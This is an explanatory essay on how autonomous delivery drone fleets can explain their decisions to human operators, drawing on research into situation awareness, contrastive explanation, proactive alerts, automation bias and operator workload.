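# Explaining Autonomous Systems to Their Human Operators: The Case of Delivery Drones

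## Supervising a fleet of delivery drones

A delivery drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a package, often a meal or a few things from a shop, to a customer's home. Software plans the flight and the aircraft carries it out without anyone steering, while a person in an operations centre, called the operator or supervisor, watches several flights at once and steps in when something goes wrong. The operator is responsible for aircraft that choose many of their own actions, and so has to know why a drone is behaving as it is. Much of that knowledge has to come from the system itself through explanations, which are messages that give the reason for a machine's past, present or expected behaviour. Supervisors of underwater survey vehicles, inspection robots and other machines that work out of their sight need explanations for the same reason.

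### From order to return

Wing, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a drone delivery service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Final Environmental Assessment for Wing Package Delivery Operations in Houston, Texas* (2026), which Wing prepared under the agency's supervision, describes a flight phase by phase. Before it can receive deliveries each day, a drone tests its systems while hovering at about six feet for about a minute. When an order comes in, Wing's planning software assigns a drone, plans a route that avoids other flights, and fixes that route before takeoff.

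If the package is at a shop away from the drone's base, the drone flies there empty. It descends to 14.5 feet, lowers a hook and moves about ten feet across a Y-shaped stand, whose arms guide the hook to the package. The pickup takes at most 90 seconds. The drone then climbs to between 150 and 300 feet and cruises at 59 miles per hour. At the customer's home, it descends to 23 feet above the yard or driveway and lowers the package on a line in about half a minute. It then flies back to its base and lands on its assigned pad.

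The fleet software chooses the drone and the route. It also signals to the aircraft that it is safe to fly, as Wing explains in an older set of answers to the public. The aircraft monitors its own systems, and if it detects a problem, it blocks the takeoff or takes a contingency action. At the destination, according to Wing's *Meet the drones taking delivery to new heights*, it checks the drop zone for obstacles such as cars or trampolines and can move to avoid them. In KIRO 7's *Drone delivery sees AI take to the skies* (2026), Bobby Healy, founder of the delivery company Manna, says such decisions should stay on board because networks can fail and nothing that affects safety should depend on one.

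The operator's remaining work is mostly monitoring. In *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, Mark Blanks describes pilots who monitor the missions, the weather, nearby air traffic and the health of the whole system, and who respond to alerts. They have no joystick and no live camera feed. According to Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*, they are trained to make safety decisions about local weather and air traffic. If a drone needs physical handling, such as repositioning on its charging pad, ground staff drive out to do it.

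### Drone 7 turns away

Imagine one operator supervising ten drones. Drone 7 is flying to a shop to collect Package 1, and halfway there it turns away.

One operator can realistically supervise ten drones. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a magazine profile, describes a pilot at the delivery company Flytrex who watches up to ten at his busiest, and who once brought a drone back when the wind picked up seconds after takeoff. *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI* (Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, 2021) studies how simulated delivery drones might explain themselves to one operator (XAI is short for explainable artificial intelligence). These drones have more freedom than Wing's. Those near a package decide among themselves which will take it, based on distance, battery and other jobs, and on a long trip one drone can pass the package to another. *Towards Explainability for a Civilian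 UAV Fleet Management using an Agent-based Approach* (Mualla, Najjar and colleagues, 2019), which describes an earlier design for the same kind of fleet, specifies that this happens without the operator's approval, so a job can move from one drone to another while the operator is looking at something else.

Suppose the operator's screen has a map with ten coloured icons and, beside it, a panel with each drone's battery level, position and status. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested a similar layout, with a video stream from each drone, for drones that search for missing people. The map shows that Drone 7 has left its line, but not where it is now going or why, whether Package 1 is still in the shop, or whether the other nine drones are about to leave their lines too. The operator also cannot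 tell whether the battery figure in the panel is correct.

According to *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a paper on the future of drone computing, one screen per drone becomes unworkable as fleets grow. Current interfaces tend either to give operators too much telemetry or to hide a critical uncertainty until failures spread, so more data would not necessarily help. Designers can improve transparency by continuously displaying the machine's state, reasons and predictions, or they can provide an explanation of the one decision that matters at the moment. In either case, they need to know what kind of surprise they are dealing with.

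### Three reasons for the surprise

Perhaps Drone 3 has already delivered Package 1, and Drone 7 is on its way to Package 2. Drone 7 is working as designed and following its current plan, but the operator still has the old plan in mind. This is an expectation gap, and it can arise even when the plan never changes. Wing's software can route flights around schools depending on the time of day, and it deliberately varies flight paths, so a bend that looks like a detour may have been in the route since before takeoff. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (2022) gives an underwater example, in which a survey vehicle breaks off its transit, surfaces for a satellite position fix and then carries on. Nobody can list in advance everything that might happen on such a mission, so the operator's expectations and the vehicle's behaviour diverge.

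Or perhaps Drone 7's battery has dropped below a set level and the drone is going home. This is a planned contingency, which means the designers provided for this departure from the current plan. The autopilot that Agrawal and Cleland-Huang describe returns a drone to its launch point when the battery runs low or the signal is lost. Similarly, if a person pulls on a Wing drone's delivery line, the drone releases the line with the package and flies back to base. Unlike in the expectation gap, Drone 7 really is no longer making its delivery, so someone or something must assign another drone to Package 1.

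The distinction between normal and unexpected situations is less clear than the definitions suggest. Mualla and colleagues classify a flight to a charging station as normal, but a drone ignoring a nearby package because it needs charging as unexpected. The drone needs charging in both cases, so the difference lies in what the person watching had reason to expect.

In a worse case, Drone 7's battery is nearly full, but a faulty gauge reports it as nearly empty. The drone turns for home just as it would in the planned contingency, and the screen shows the same message, "returning to base, battery low". This is a malfunction, meaning behaviour outside the design, and the drone cannot detect the false reading that caused it.

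Many researchers model a drone as a BDI agent, a program that chooses its actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are its stored information about the world, its desires are outcomes it might pursue, and its intentions are the outcomes it has committed itself to. The 2019 design by Mualla and colleagues includes a sample record of a drone's beliefs, desires and intentions. Package 1 is for a townhouse with no charger, and Package 2 is for a school that has one. Both are 20 minutes away, and the battery will last 22 minutes. The drone's desire is to deliver both packages, its intention is to deliver Package 2, and its plan is to fly to the school. A reader can infer that the drone may have chosen the school because it would reach the townhouse with two minutes of power left and nowhere to charge.

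An explanation of an expectation gap or a planned contingency needs little more than entries like these and the rule that connects them to the action. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design that collects all of a robot's sensor data, beliefs and changes of plan in one place for this purpose. In its example, a rover patrolling a nuclear waste store is heading for Waypoint B when it detects an obstacle and goes to Waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, the system can cite the sensor reading, the belief that followed from it, and the rule against collisions. The design had not yet been implemented when the paper was written, but the same logic applies directly to Drone 7.

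If the battery will really last 60 minutes and the 22 minutes in the record comes from a broken gauge, the record and the explanation stay the same. The explanation still correctly describes how the drone made its choice, but it is wrong about the battery. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang staged errors of this sort. In one of their scenarios, a drone misidentifies an object on the ground as a person and starts tracking it. In every scenario, the explanation on the screen reflected the drone's assessment, whether or not it was correct.

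Catching such an error requires independent evidence, such as a second sensor, a report from another drone, or a picture. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest sending an image of the supposed obstacle with the explanation so that the operator can check it. This would be hard in an operations centre like Wing's, which has no live camera feed, and an image would not reveal a faulty battery gauge.

The system can alert the operator to some malfunctions. In another scenario by Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, the command to return to base fails, and the screen displays a request for human control to prevent a crash. Software can detect this kind of failure because the drone's movement doesn't match the order. By contrast, a faulty gauge might read full when the battery is almost empty. Drone 7 would then keep flying towards Package 1 as expected, so the operator would see no turn to question and the system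 would have no change of plan to explain.

### Awareness, mental models and trust

The operator of Drone 7 is a human on the loop, which means that the drone acts without needing approval while a person watches and may intervene. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) describes this arrangement as autonomy by default, with human intervention when needed. If Drone 7 needed approval before turning, the operator would be in the loop and would know about the turn from having approved it. An operator on the loop has to learn about the turn some other way, and in time to act on it. According to Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, acting on it typically means making a new plan, overriding a decision, withdrawing a permission or taking temporary control.

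The terms for the human's role are not settled. In a footnote to the 2021 study, Mualla and colleagues define the human on the loop as someone who perceives what the system does but cannot influence it, though they described human-in-the-loop control in their 2019 design for a very similar fleet. The narrow definition fits their experiment, in which people watched a simulation and filled in a questionnaire, but not the Flytrex pilot who brought a drone back out of the wind.

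The operator needs situation awareness. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (2024) quotes Mica Endsley's standard 1995 definition and breaks it into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Perception means noticing that Drone 7 has left its line. Comprehension means understanding that it did so because Drone 3 has delivered Package 1. Projection means expecting Drone 7 at the second shop in a few minutes and seeing that no other flight is in its way. A map easily supports perception but provides almost no help with comprehension or projection.

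*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) notes that operators can make bad decisions even when their awareness is excellent. An operator might understand that Drone 7 is returning on a low battery and still order it to collect the package first.

Comprehension and projection both draw on the operator's mental model, a working idea of how the drone decides and what it can do. An operator who thinks a drone keeps its package until delivery will take the turn for a fault, while one who knows that drones swap jobs may pay it little attention. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review of the field, traces surprise to actions that differ from what the agent did before, or that seem unusual or contrary to plan. The difficulty arises partly because people and drones represent a task differently. *Computing on the Fly* describes an operator who thinks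 of the task as delivering to the north entrance if the weather is clear and otherwise waiting. Present systems need this expressed as low-level parameters, which make the intention hard to recognise.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output while overlooking evidence against it. Suppose the screen shows the low-battery message for Drone 7, while the panel beside it shows that the drone left its charging pad six minutes ago with a full battery. An operator who accepts the message without considering the takeoff charge shows automation bias. Giving a reason with the message could help by naming something the operator can check, but it could also make a false message sound more plausible.

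The remedy is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. An operator who doubts every message from ten drones will have no time left to supervise them. If messages about job swaps have always been right but the battery gauge on Drone 7 has misread twice this month, a well-calibrated operator acts on a job-swap message at once and checks a battery message from Drone 7 before acting on it.

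### Explaining to someone else

An explanation that suits the operator may be little use to anyone else. Luckcuck and colleagues advise designers to decide at the start who the system will explain itself to and what it will be doing at the time. The operator has nine other aircraft to watch and needs a one-sentence explanation, such as "Drone 7 is going to Package 2 because Drone 3 has delivered Package 1." In an emergency, even that may be too long, because reading it takes time the operator could use to avert the danger.

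An engineer looking into the same turn wants the raw gauge readings, the threshold and the software version. Luckcuck and colleagues note that some existing explanation tools rely on debugging features, which probably makes them better suited to software developers than to other people. A safety inspector wants to know what the machine would refuse to do. In the rover example, the inspector asks why the machine can't go to a waypoint that is too close to a drum of waste, and the system tries out the instruction internally and reports the rule that blocks it. The inspector might test Drone 7 by proposing a route over a school at noon.

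An accident investigator cannot assume that the drone's estimates were correct, and so needs measurements from other sources and a record of what the operator's screen showed and when. The customer who ordered Package 1 mostly wants to know when it will arrive. If Drone 3 has already delivered it, the customer does not need to know that Drone 7 also set out.

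## Theories of what a supervisor needs to be told

Human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, start from situation awareness and work out what a display should show the operator all the time. Philosophers and psychologists start from the question a surprised person asks and work out what would answer it. Drone 7's turn is a fair test of both approaches, because the operator has to make sense of it whether the cause is a job swap, a low battery or a broken gauge.

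### A display with three levels

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out what a machine would have to show to support each of Endsley's three levels of awareness. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, its goal and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints that shaped the plan. Level 3 covers what the machine expects to happen next, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are. The model also draws on the BDI framework, so a drone that records its beliefs, desires and intentions already holds much of this information.

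For Drone 7, the display might look like this:

| Level | After a job swap | On a low battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State, goal and action | Flying to Package 2. Battery 71%. | Returning to base. Battery 24%. |
| 2. Reasoning | Drone 3 has delivered Package 1. Drone 7 is the nearest free drone to Package 2. | Battery is below the 25% return level. |
| 3. Projection and uncertainty | Pickup in 3 to 4 minutes. | Landing in 3 minutes with 14 to 18% left. Package 1 will be 10 to 15 minutes late. |

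The ranges at level 3 follow the advice of Chen and colleagues, who found in earlier research that numerical probabilities confuse people. Much of the display could be graphical. Chen and colleagues describe a design by Kilgore and Voshell in which a vehicle's icon grows larger the sooner it can reach the target and fades if it lacks the equipment for the job. On such a map, Drone 5's icon would be faint because its battery was too low, so the operator could see at a glance why Drone 7 was going to Package 2 even though Drone 5 was closer.

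In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below, but a display can leave out a level. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough. An operator who has to find another drone for Package 1 needs to know that Drone 7 is going home and how late the package will be, but can learn later why the drone is going home.

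Leaving out the reasoning, though, removes the part that the operator can correct. A follow-up paper, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes an agent whose plan respects three constraints, one of which the operator knows to be unimportant. Suppose Drone 7 takes a long route around a school at noon on a public holiday, when the school is closed. The operator can tell the system to ignore the school, but only if the display shows that the school is the reason for the slow route.

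The model works less well when a gauge is faulty. If the gauge reads full when the battery is almost empty, levels 1 and 2 repeat the false reading, and the drone calculates its level 3 predictions from the same number, so all three levels look reassuring. Level 3 can also include the machine's reliability and past performance. A note that this gauge has misread twice this month would be useful, provided that someone caught the earlier errors.

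All this also takes time to read, since three levels for ten drones make thirty entries. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information, but later experiments have not always found that it does.

### "Why this and not that?"

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out how people explain things to one another. Its main conclusion is that when people ask why an event happened, they are asking why it happened instead of something else. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls the event the "fact" and the alternative the "foil".

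If an operator asks why Drone 7 turned, the foil might be that it carried on to Package 1, and a good answer is that Drone 3 has already delivered that package. If the operator meant "why Drone 7 and not Drone 5?", the answer is that Drone 5's battery was too low. If the operator expected Drone 7 to go home, the answer is that it had enough power for another job. All three answers are true, but an operator with one of these foils in mind will find the other two useless.

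Lipton's rule for choosing among the causes of a fact is to cite one that has no counterpart in the history of the foil, the alternative that did not happen. "Package 2 was waiting" fails as an answer to "why not Drone 5?" because Package 2 was waiting for both drones. Battery level works as an answer because it differs between them. A contrastive explanation, which accounts for why the fact occurred rather than the foil, is also shorter than a full one because the system can leave out everything the two cases share.

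What remains may still be too much to tell a supervisor. A drone's return on low battery depends on the return threshold, the distance to the shop, the age of the battery, the morning's headwind and the fact that the motors use electricity. According to Miller, people pick one or two causes from such a list, favouring abnormal ones. They attribute the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to its faulty seals, not to the oxygen in the atmosphere, though the explosion needed both. The return threshold applies to every flight, so the headwind is the better explanation of why Drone 7 turned back today.

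People also prefer a cause that accounts for several events. If Drones 2, 7 and 9 all turn back within a minute, "strong headwind" explains all three. People tend to explain a successful action by its goal and a failed one by whatever got in the way, which would favour "going to Package 2" for the job swap and "battery too low" for the abandoned delivery.

Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that some why-questions have no hidden foil and ask only about plain facts. On their account, people usually ask these questions out of curiosity, and the answer needs an unbroken chain of causes. People typically ask contrastive questions, they argue, after seeing something unexpected. Most of an operator's questions begin with a surprise, so this objection matters little for the operator. An accident investigator looking into the same turn may well want the whole chain.

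### When the system does not know the alternative

An operator with nine other aircraft to watch may type only "why?", or nothing at all. If the system reads the question as "why did Drone 7 turn instead of not turning?", answering it amounts to listing every cause, as Lipton showed. Miller suggests asking the person for the foil (the alternative they have in mind) where possible, or else inferring it from what was abnormal or from where the person is looking. Asking would often take longer than the operator can spare.

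In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people infer the foil, the alternative a questioner has in mind when asking why something happened. They divided 200 participants into groups and gave them 15 short stories. One group read a why-question after each story and chose the foil. Other groups judged what might happen next, which alternative was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. The chosen foils correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82), followed by closeness (0.62) and expectations about what would happen next (0.58). People seem to work out the foil by looking back from the outcome.

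A system that only compares Drone 7's turn with its old plan could therefore answer the wrong question. It would explain why the drone didn't continue to Package 1, as the operator expected before the turn. But once the drone has flown straight past its own base, the operator may be wondering why it didn't land there.

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. Llama 3.1 70B picked the most common human answer in 12 of the 15 stories and GPT-5.2 in 10. Two much smaller models did so in six and five, about the number expected from guessing among three options. Besch and Gerstenberg concluded that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question. Newer models may do better, but they won't have a list of three possible foils to choose from when an operator asks a question.

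Another approach is to predict the foil from how people usually think about the task. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that recommends exercises and explains each one by comparing it with the choice an average person would probably make. In an experiment with 628 people, those who saw these comparisons improved more at making the decisions unaided than those who saw ordinary justifications of the system's choice, and they were no less accurate when using the system. Predicted foils also produced more learning than random ones, but that difference was only marginally significant. The participants chose exercises online rather than supervising aircraft, so the result is encouraging for drones but not conclusive.

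*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) applies a similar idea to robots. The robot keeps a model of what the user expects it to do, compares this with its actual plan, and chooses the statement that would bring the two closest together. For Drone 7, this would usually mean announcing the new destination. The weak point is the model of the user, since the software can't confirm that the operator read its last message.

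A simple safeguard is to state the foil in the message: "Drone 7 is going to Package 2 instead of Package 1, because Drone 3 has delivered Package 1." If the system has guessed the wrong foil, the operator can at least see which question it answered.

### Explaining before the operator asks

Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018) give the most detailed account of when a machine should explain itself unprompted in *Explanation to Avert Surprise*. While developing autonomous agents at the research institute SRI International, they noticed that an agent would sometimes veer away from its destination, in a turn much like Drone 7's. They almost always suspected a fault at first, then found that the agent had a good reason, such as a more urgent task. This experience led them to propose that averting such surprise should be a primary reason for giving explanations.

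One theory sorts explanations by purpose. An explanation to inform answers a basic question about goals or plans: "Drone 7 is flying to the shop to collect Package 1." It is most useful while the operator is still learning the system. An explanation to reconcile accounts for behavior that conflicts with what the operator expects, as when Drone 7 abandons Package 1 for Package 2. It works best before the drone changes course, when it can prevent the surprise and leave the operator time to send a different drone. An explanation to prime prepares the operator to help: "Drone 7 can't tell whether the object in the yard is a toy or an animal. Should it deliver or return?" The request includes its reason so that the operator can give a sensible answer.

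Most of Gervasio and colleagues' paper concerns explanations that reconcile, specifically proactive ones, which the machine gives before anyone asks. Building a full model of each operator's expectations would be difficult, so they rely on what a reasonable person would expect of a cooperative machine. They list seven triggers, which are situations where such an expectation is likely to fail. The messages here show how each trigger might apply to deliveries.

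| Trigger | What the operator expects | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Historical deviation | The drone will act as it has before in similar situations | "Drone 7 is abandoning a pickup it normally completes: motor overheating." |
| Unusual situation | Normal operation | "Drone 7 is holding away from the shop: emergency helicopter landing nearby." |
| Human knowledge limitation | The drone has the same information as the operator | "Drone 7 is going round the park: it has measured gusts that are not in the forecast." |
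| Preference violation | The drone will follow stated preferences | "Drone 7 is crossing the school area at noon to avoid another aircraft." |
| Indistinguishable effects | The drone will take the obvious option | "Drone 7 will collect Package 4 before Package 2. Either order takes the same time." |
| Plan deviation | The drone will follow its plan | "Drone 7 is switching to Package 2: Drone 3 has delivered Package 1." |
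| Indirect trajectory | The drone will move towards its goal | "Drone 7 is still going to Package 1, but is flying east first to avoid a crane." |

Software could detect many of these situations without knowing anything about the particular operator. It could search flight logs for what drones usually do in similar conditions, or flag any situation that occurs less often than a set rate. For an indirect trajectory, it could compare the drone's real destination with the one its heading suggests. For a plan deviation, it can assume that people expect a drone to stay on its current course. Gervasio and colleagues add that when a drone diverts to a new task, naming the task may be enough, but when it reorders tasks the operator already knew about, the message has to give the reason.

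The list handles the job swap and the real low battery well, but not the false low-battery reading, for which the plan-deviation trigger would promptly give the operator a clear but incorrect message. The trigger for human knowledge limitations could make this worse, because it is based on the assumption that the drone has better information when it and the operator disagree. When the gauge is broken, the operator has better information.

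Ten drones could also trigger many explanations in an hour. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) proposes a way to reduce the number. The robot records which actions the user expects to follow which, and explains only actions that this record does not cover. If the record starts empty, the robot explains every action the first time it occurs, so a new operator would get many explanations in the first shift and fewer in later ones.

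Gervasio and colleagues tried proactive explanations on four people in mid-2017. The participants looked at snapshots of a fictional operation in which drones fought fires and rescued groups of people, and had to work out what the drones were doing. In the baseline condition, they could see each drone's assignment and the known fires and groups, and ask basic questions. In the proactive condition, they also got pop-up messages explaining certain decisions in advance. All four found the messages useful, and one called them "very helpful, particularly anything that was counterintuitive or represented a big change."

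Four people can't show how common that reaction is. If only half of all operators would find such messages useful, four chosen at random would still all approve one time in sixteen. The paper reports no measure of whether the messages made anyone faster, more accurate or better at noticing when a drone was wrong. A study this small is better at finding things the designers had not thought of. All the participants wanted to know the overall plan and the drones' priorities, and they expected the drones to deal with every fire and every group, with a strong preference for saving people. Messages about single decisions don't show that plan or those priorities, which suggests that pop-ups would need to be accompanied by a display of the fleet's plan.

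### How much time the operator has

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report, distinguishes display transparency from explainability. Display transparency gives a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, while explainability gives an account, usually afterwards, of the logic that led to an action. On Drone 7's screen, the current destination, reason and arrival time would provide display transparency. An account of how the software compared all ten drones and chose Drone 7 for Package 2 would be an explanation in the report's sense, which is narrower than the everyday one.

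The committee thinks that whether a display or a longer explanation can affect a decision depends on how much time the operator has. At 59 miles per hour, a drone three miles from base will be back in about three minutes, and the operator may want to reassign Package 1 well before then. Only the display is quick enough to help with that decision. A longer explanation that evening could still improve the operator's mental model, so that the next job swap doesn't alarm them. When operators have time to review a recommendation before acting on it, both can influence the decision.

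Proactive messages fall between the two. The committee defines explanations as backward-looking but makes an exception for those that anticipate a question. A one-sentence warning before a turn takes hardly longer to read than a label on the map. The message's length and timing probably matter more to the operator than its category.

The committee also reports an opposing view, from a 2021 paper by a different Miller. On this view, people in demanding operations will be too busy to evaluate the system even from a live display, so they must learn what they need in training and briefings beforehand or in reviews afterwards. The committee left the question open for research. For deliveries, the answer probably depends on the event. Operators can learn in training that drones swap packages, but not that Drone 7's gauge broke this morning.

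According to Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, a good review requires an agent that can explain which alternatives it considered while planning and why it rejected them, what it did, how events diverged from the plan, and how it adapted. The agent should explain all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar. Drone 7 would therefore have to store its reasons for turning, and the options it rejected, at the moment it turned.

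### Simplicity and adequacy

The committee borrows the word "soliloquies" for explanations that give a system's entire chain of reasoning. Mualla and colleagues instead aim for parsimonious explanations, which they define as the simplest that still describe the situation adequately. Their design uses contrasts and filters to remove unnecessary detail.

Whether a message is adequate depends on what the operator has to decide. "Returning to base, battery low" is enough for reassigning Package 1 but not for deciding whether to believe the gauge. "Returning to base, battery 24%, was full at takeoff six minutes ago" is enough for both decisions and still fits on one line. But a designer can't attach every possible check to every message from ten drones, and the choice of what to leave out affects which errors the operator can catch.

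Langley and colleagues favour explanations that start at an abstract level and let the person ask for more detail. This keeps the first message short and works well when a job swap puzzles the operator. It is less suited to malfunctions, because an operator who finds the short message plausible has no reason to ask for more. A better rule might be to add detail automatically when the system's own data conflict. For example, software could flag a battery that falls from full to 24% in six minutes.

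### Persuasion and judgement

A more basic objection is that a fluent explanation can persuade the operator without improving their judgement. Miller acknowledges that explanations can be used to persuade. A designer who wants to create trust might prefer a convincing but less likely explanation to the true cause, even though the person asking wants to understand the decision. The National Academies committee cites studies in which explanations encouraged over-reliance even when they gave people no meaningful new information.

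Adding detail to an explanation does not prevent misplaced trust. Miller describes research in which people rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as a likelier explanation of a trip to a restaurant than either reason alone, although two things together can never be more probable than either one alone. An operator who would have questioned "battery low" might likewise accept "battery low and headwind strong". In one experiment in the 2018 follow-up paper to the transparency model, adding the age of the information to a stated reason made people more trusting and worse at the task.

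Chen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They aimed for calibrated trust and did not expect transparency to raise trust in every case. A display therefore succeeds if operators accept the machine's correct decisions and override its wrong ones. Operators' reports that they trust the drone more are not enough to show that the display works.

Another objective measure, which Langley and colleagues suggest, is whether people can predict what the agent will do in new situations. This would identify operators who accepted the explanations without learning anything, but it wouldn't show whether an operator would notice the broken gauge. An operator who understands Drone 7's return rule will correctly predict that it turns for home at a reading of 24%, even though the battery is nearly full. To find out whether an explanation helps in that case, experimenters would have to mix true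 and false low-battery messages and count how often operators act on the true ones and check the false ones.

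## Theories of how people and autonomous agents should share the work

An operator who gets a good message about why Drone 7 turned still needs the skill to judge whether the message is right, the time to read it while another drone is in trouble, and a command that would change what Drone 7 does next. Whether the operator has these depends on how designers divide the work between the person and the machines.

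### The work left over

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, used examples from process plants and flight decks to describe how designers who regard operators as unreliable try to replace them with as much automation as possible. The operator tends to be left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that often comes with little support. In a delivery fleet, the software would handle ordinary trips, and the operator would have to deal with problems such as a battery gauge that contradicts the drone's flight time.

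The operator also loses practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced plant operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while novices made it swing above and below the target. Someone who has only watched for months may be a novice again, and has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Wing's pilots have no joystick, so they have little manual skill to lose, but they could lose skill in diagnosis. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and an operator who last met a false battery reading in a training course two years ago may not consider that cause when Drone 7 turns for home.

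Operators who control a plant by hand also keep a mental picture of its current state. According to Bainbridge, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build that picture. An operator who turns to Drone 7 after half an hour with other drones has no such picture, and must decide based on little more than the message.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier, because even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a display for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Companies also install planning software because it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, so the operator can't check its decisions as they happen, only whether the result looks acceptable. If the operator must follow each decision, Bainbridge argues, the computer has to use methods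 and a pace that a person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. A fleet that always sends the nearest drone with enough charge would be easier to check than one that recalculates ten routes every second.

Bainbridge's remedies include having operators control the system by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training has to teach general strategies. The last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. A delivery company would therefore have to pay for more practice as its drones became more reliable.

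*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to the remedies, observing that training, procedures and automation usually treat variation in human performance as a liability, though few of them would work without it. The operator who knows that today is a holiday and sends Drone 7 past the empty school is right to depart from the usual procedure.

### What a machine team player has to do

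Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, start from what people need to work together. They must agree, often tacitly, to pursue shared goals and to signal before dropping out, an agreement the paper calls the Basic Compact. They must be able to predict and redirect one another. They also need common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions that they repair when a misunderstanding appears. The paper derives ten challenges for machines from these requirements. The right-hand column shows what each might require of a delivery fleet.

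| Challenge | What the drone system would have to provide |
|---|---|
| Keep the Basic Compact | A notice that Drone 7 can't collect Package 1, before it abandons the job |
| Model the other participants | An estimate of whether the operator is busy with another drone |
| Be predictable | The same return rule on every flight, or a notice when the rule changes |
| Be directable | Commands to hold, reroute, land or reassign a job |
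| Reveal status and intentions | Drone 7's next destination as well as its position |
| Interpret signals | Software that treats repeated checks of Drone 7's battery as a sign of doubt |
| Negotiate goals | A choice between a late delivery and a smaller battery reserve |
| Plan collaboratively | A draft plan that the operator can amend |
| Help manage attention | Routine job-swap notices that wait until an emergency is over |
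| Control coordination costs | A one-line message with the likely response beside it |

Designers often shorten this list to say that an agent should be observable, predictable and directable. Explanations and displays help make an agent observable and predictable, but operators need controls to direct it. Suppose the screen shows "Returning to base, battery 24%, was full at takeoff six minutes ago", and the operator suspects the gauge is wrong. If the only available command is "return to base", the operator can't act on that suspicion. The operator needs a way to request a second voltage reading, hold the drone over a safe spot, or send it to the nearest landing pad.

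An unrestricted override would be dangerous because the battery might really be low. Klein and colleagues favour policies, which are limits on the machine's behaviour that people can change without rewriting the code. A policy might let the operator lower the return level for one flight if a second reading supports the change, or stop job swaps for the whole fleet during a storm.

Some of the ten challenges conflict. Klein and colleagues warn that adapting to an operator makes a machine harder for that operator to predict. The robot described earlier, which stops explaining actions once the user has learned to expect them, has this drawback. When no message appears, the operator can't tell whether the software has classified the action as familiar or failed to detect it.

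Common ground also requires knowing what the other party has seen. In an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display, and the brigade commander telephoned a staff member to make sure he had noticed it. The display gave the commander no way to check who had seen the event. Drone software has the same problem unless it requires the operator to acknowledge what it displays.

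The paper also describes aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing without alerting the crew until it can barely compensate any further. The pilots then take over late and unprepared. Bainbridge had made a similar point about process plants and concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. A drone might likewise compensate for a weakening motor by running the others harder, so its path on the map would look normal. The usual solution is an alarm with a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues say such alarms tend to go off too early or too late.

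They doubted that any machine they could foresee would be able to enter fully into the Basic Compact, and they compared future agents to a novice or a young child who takes instructions literally. Language models have since made machines far less literal, but a drone that converses well can still fail to report that it is about to abandon a job.

### How many drones?

All this coordination takes up the operator's time. One way to count the cost is through fan-out, the number of machines that one operator can supervise effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to restore acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich call this second quantity interaction effort, because much of it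 is thinking and is hard to time. Each robot takes up IT ÷ (NT + IT) of the operator's attention, and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

Fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

If a drone can fly for 9 minutes unattended and then needs 1 minute of the operator's time, it takes up a tenth of the operator's attention, so one operator can handle 10 drones, a fan-out of 10. The "plus one" in the fan-out formula is the drone the operator is dealing with while the other nine fly unattended.

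If explanations add 15 seconds of reading to each interaction, fan-out falls to 9 ÷ 1.25 + 1 = 8.2, or eight drones in practice. For fan-out to return to ten, neglect time would have to rise to 11.25 minutes, so each extra second of reading must add nine seconds of flight without attention. Fan-out would also return to ten if the explanation saved 15 seconds of searching through panels.

Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot's measured neglect time depends partly on trust, because people who distrust a robot intervene sooner. A reassuring message could therefore lengthen neglect time even if the message was based on a broken gauge, and the longer time would count as an improvement under the formula.

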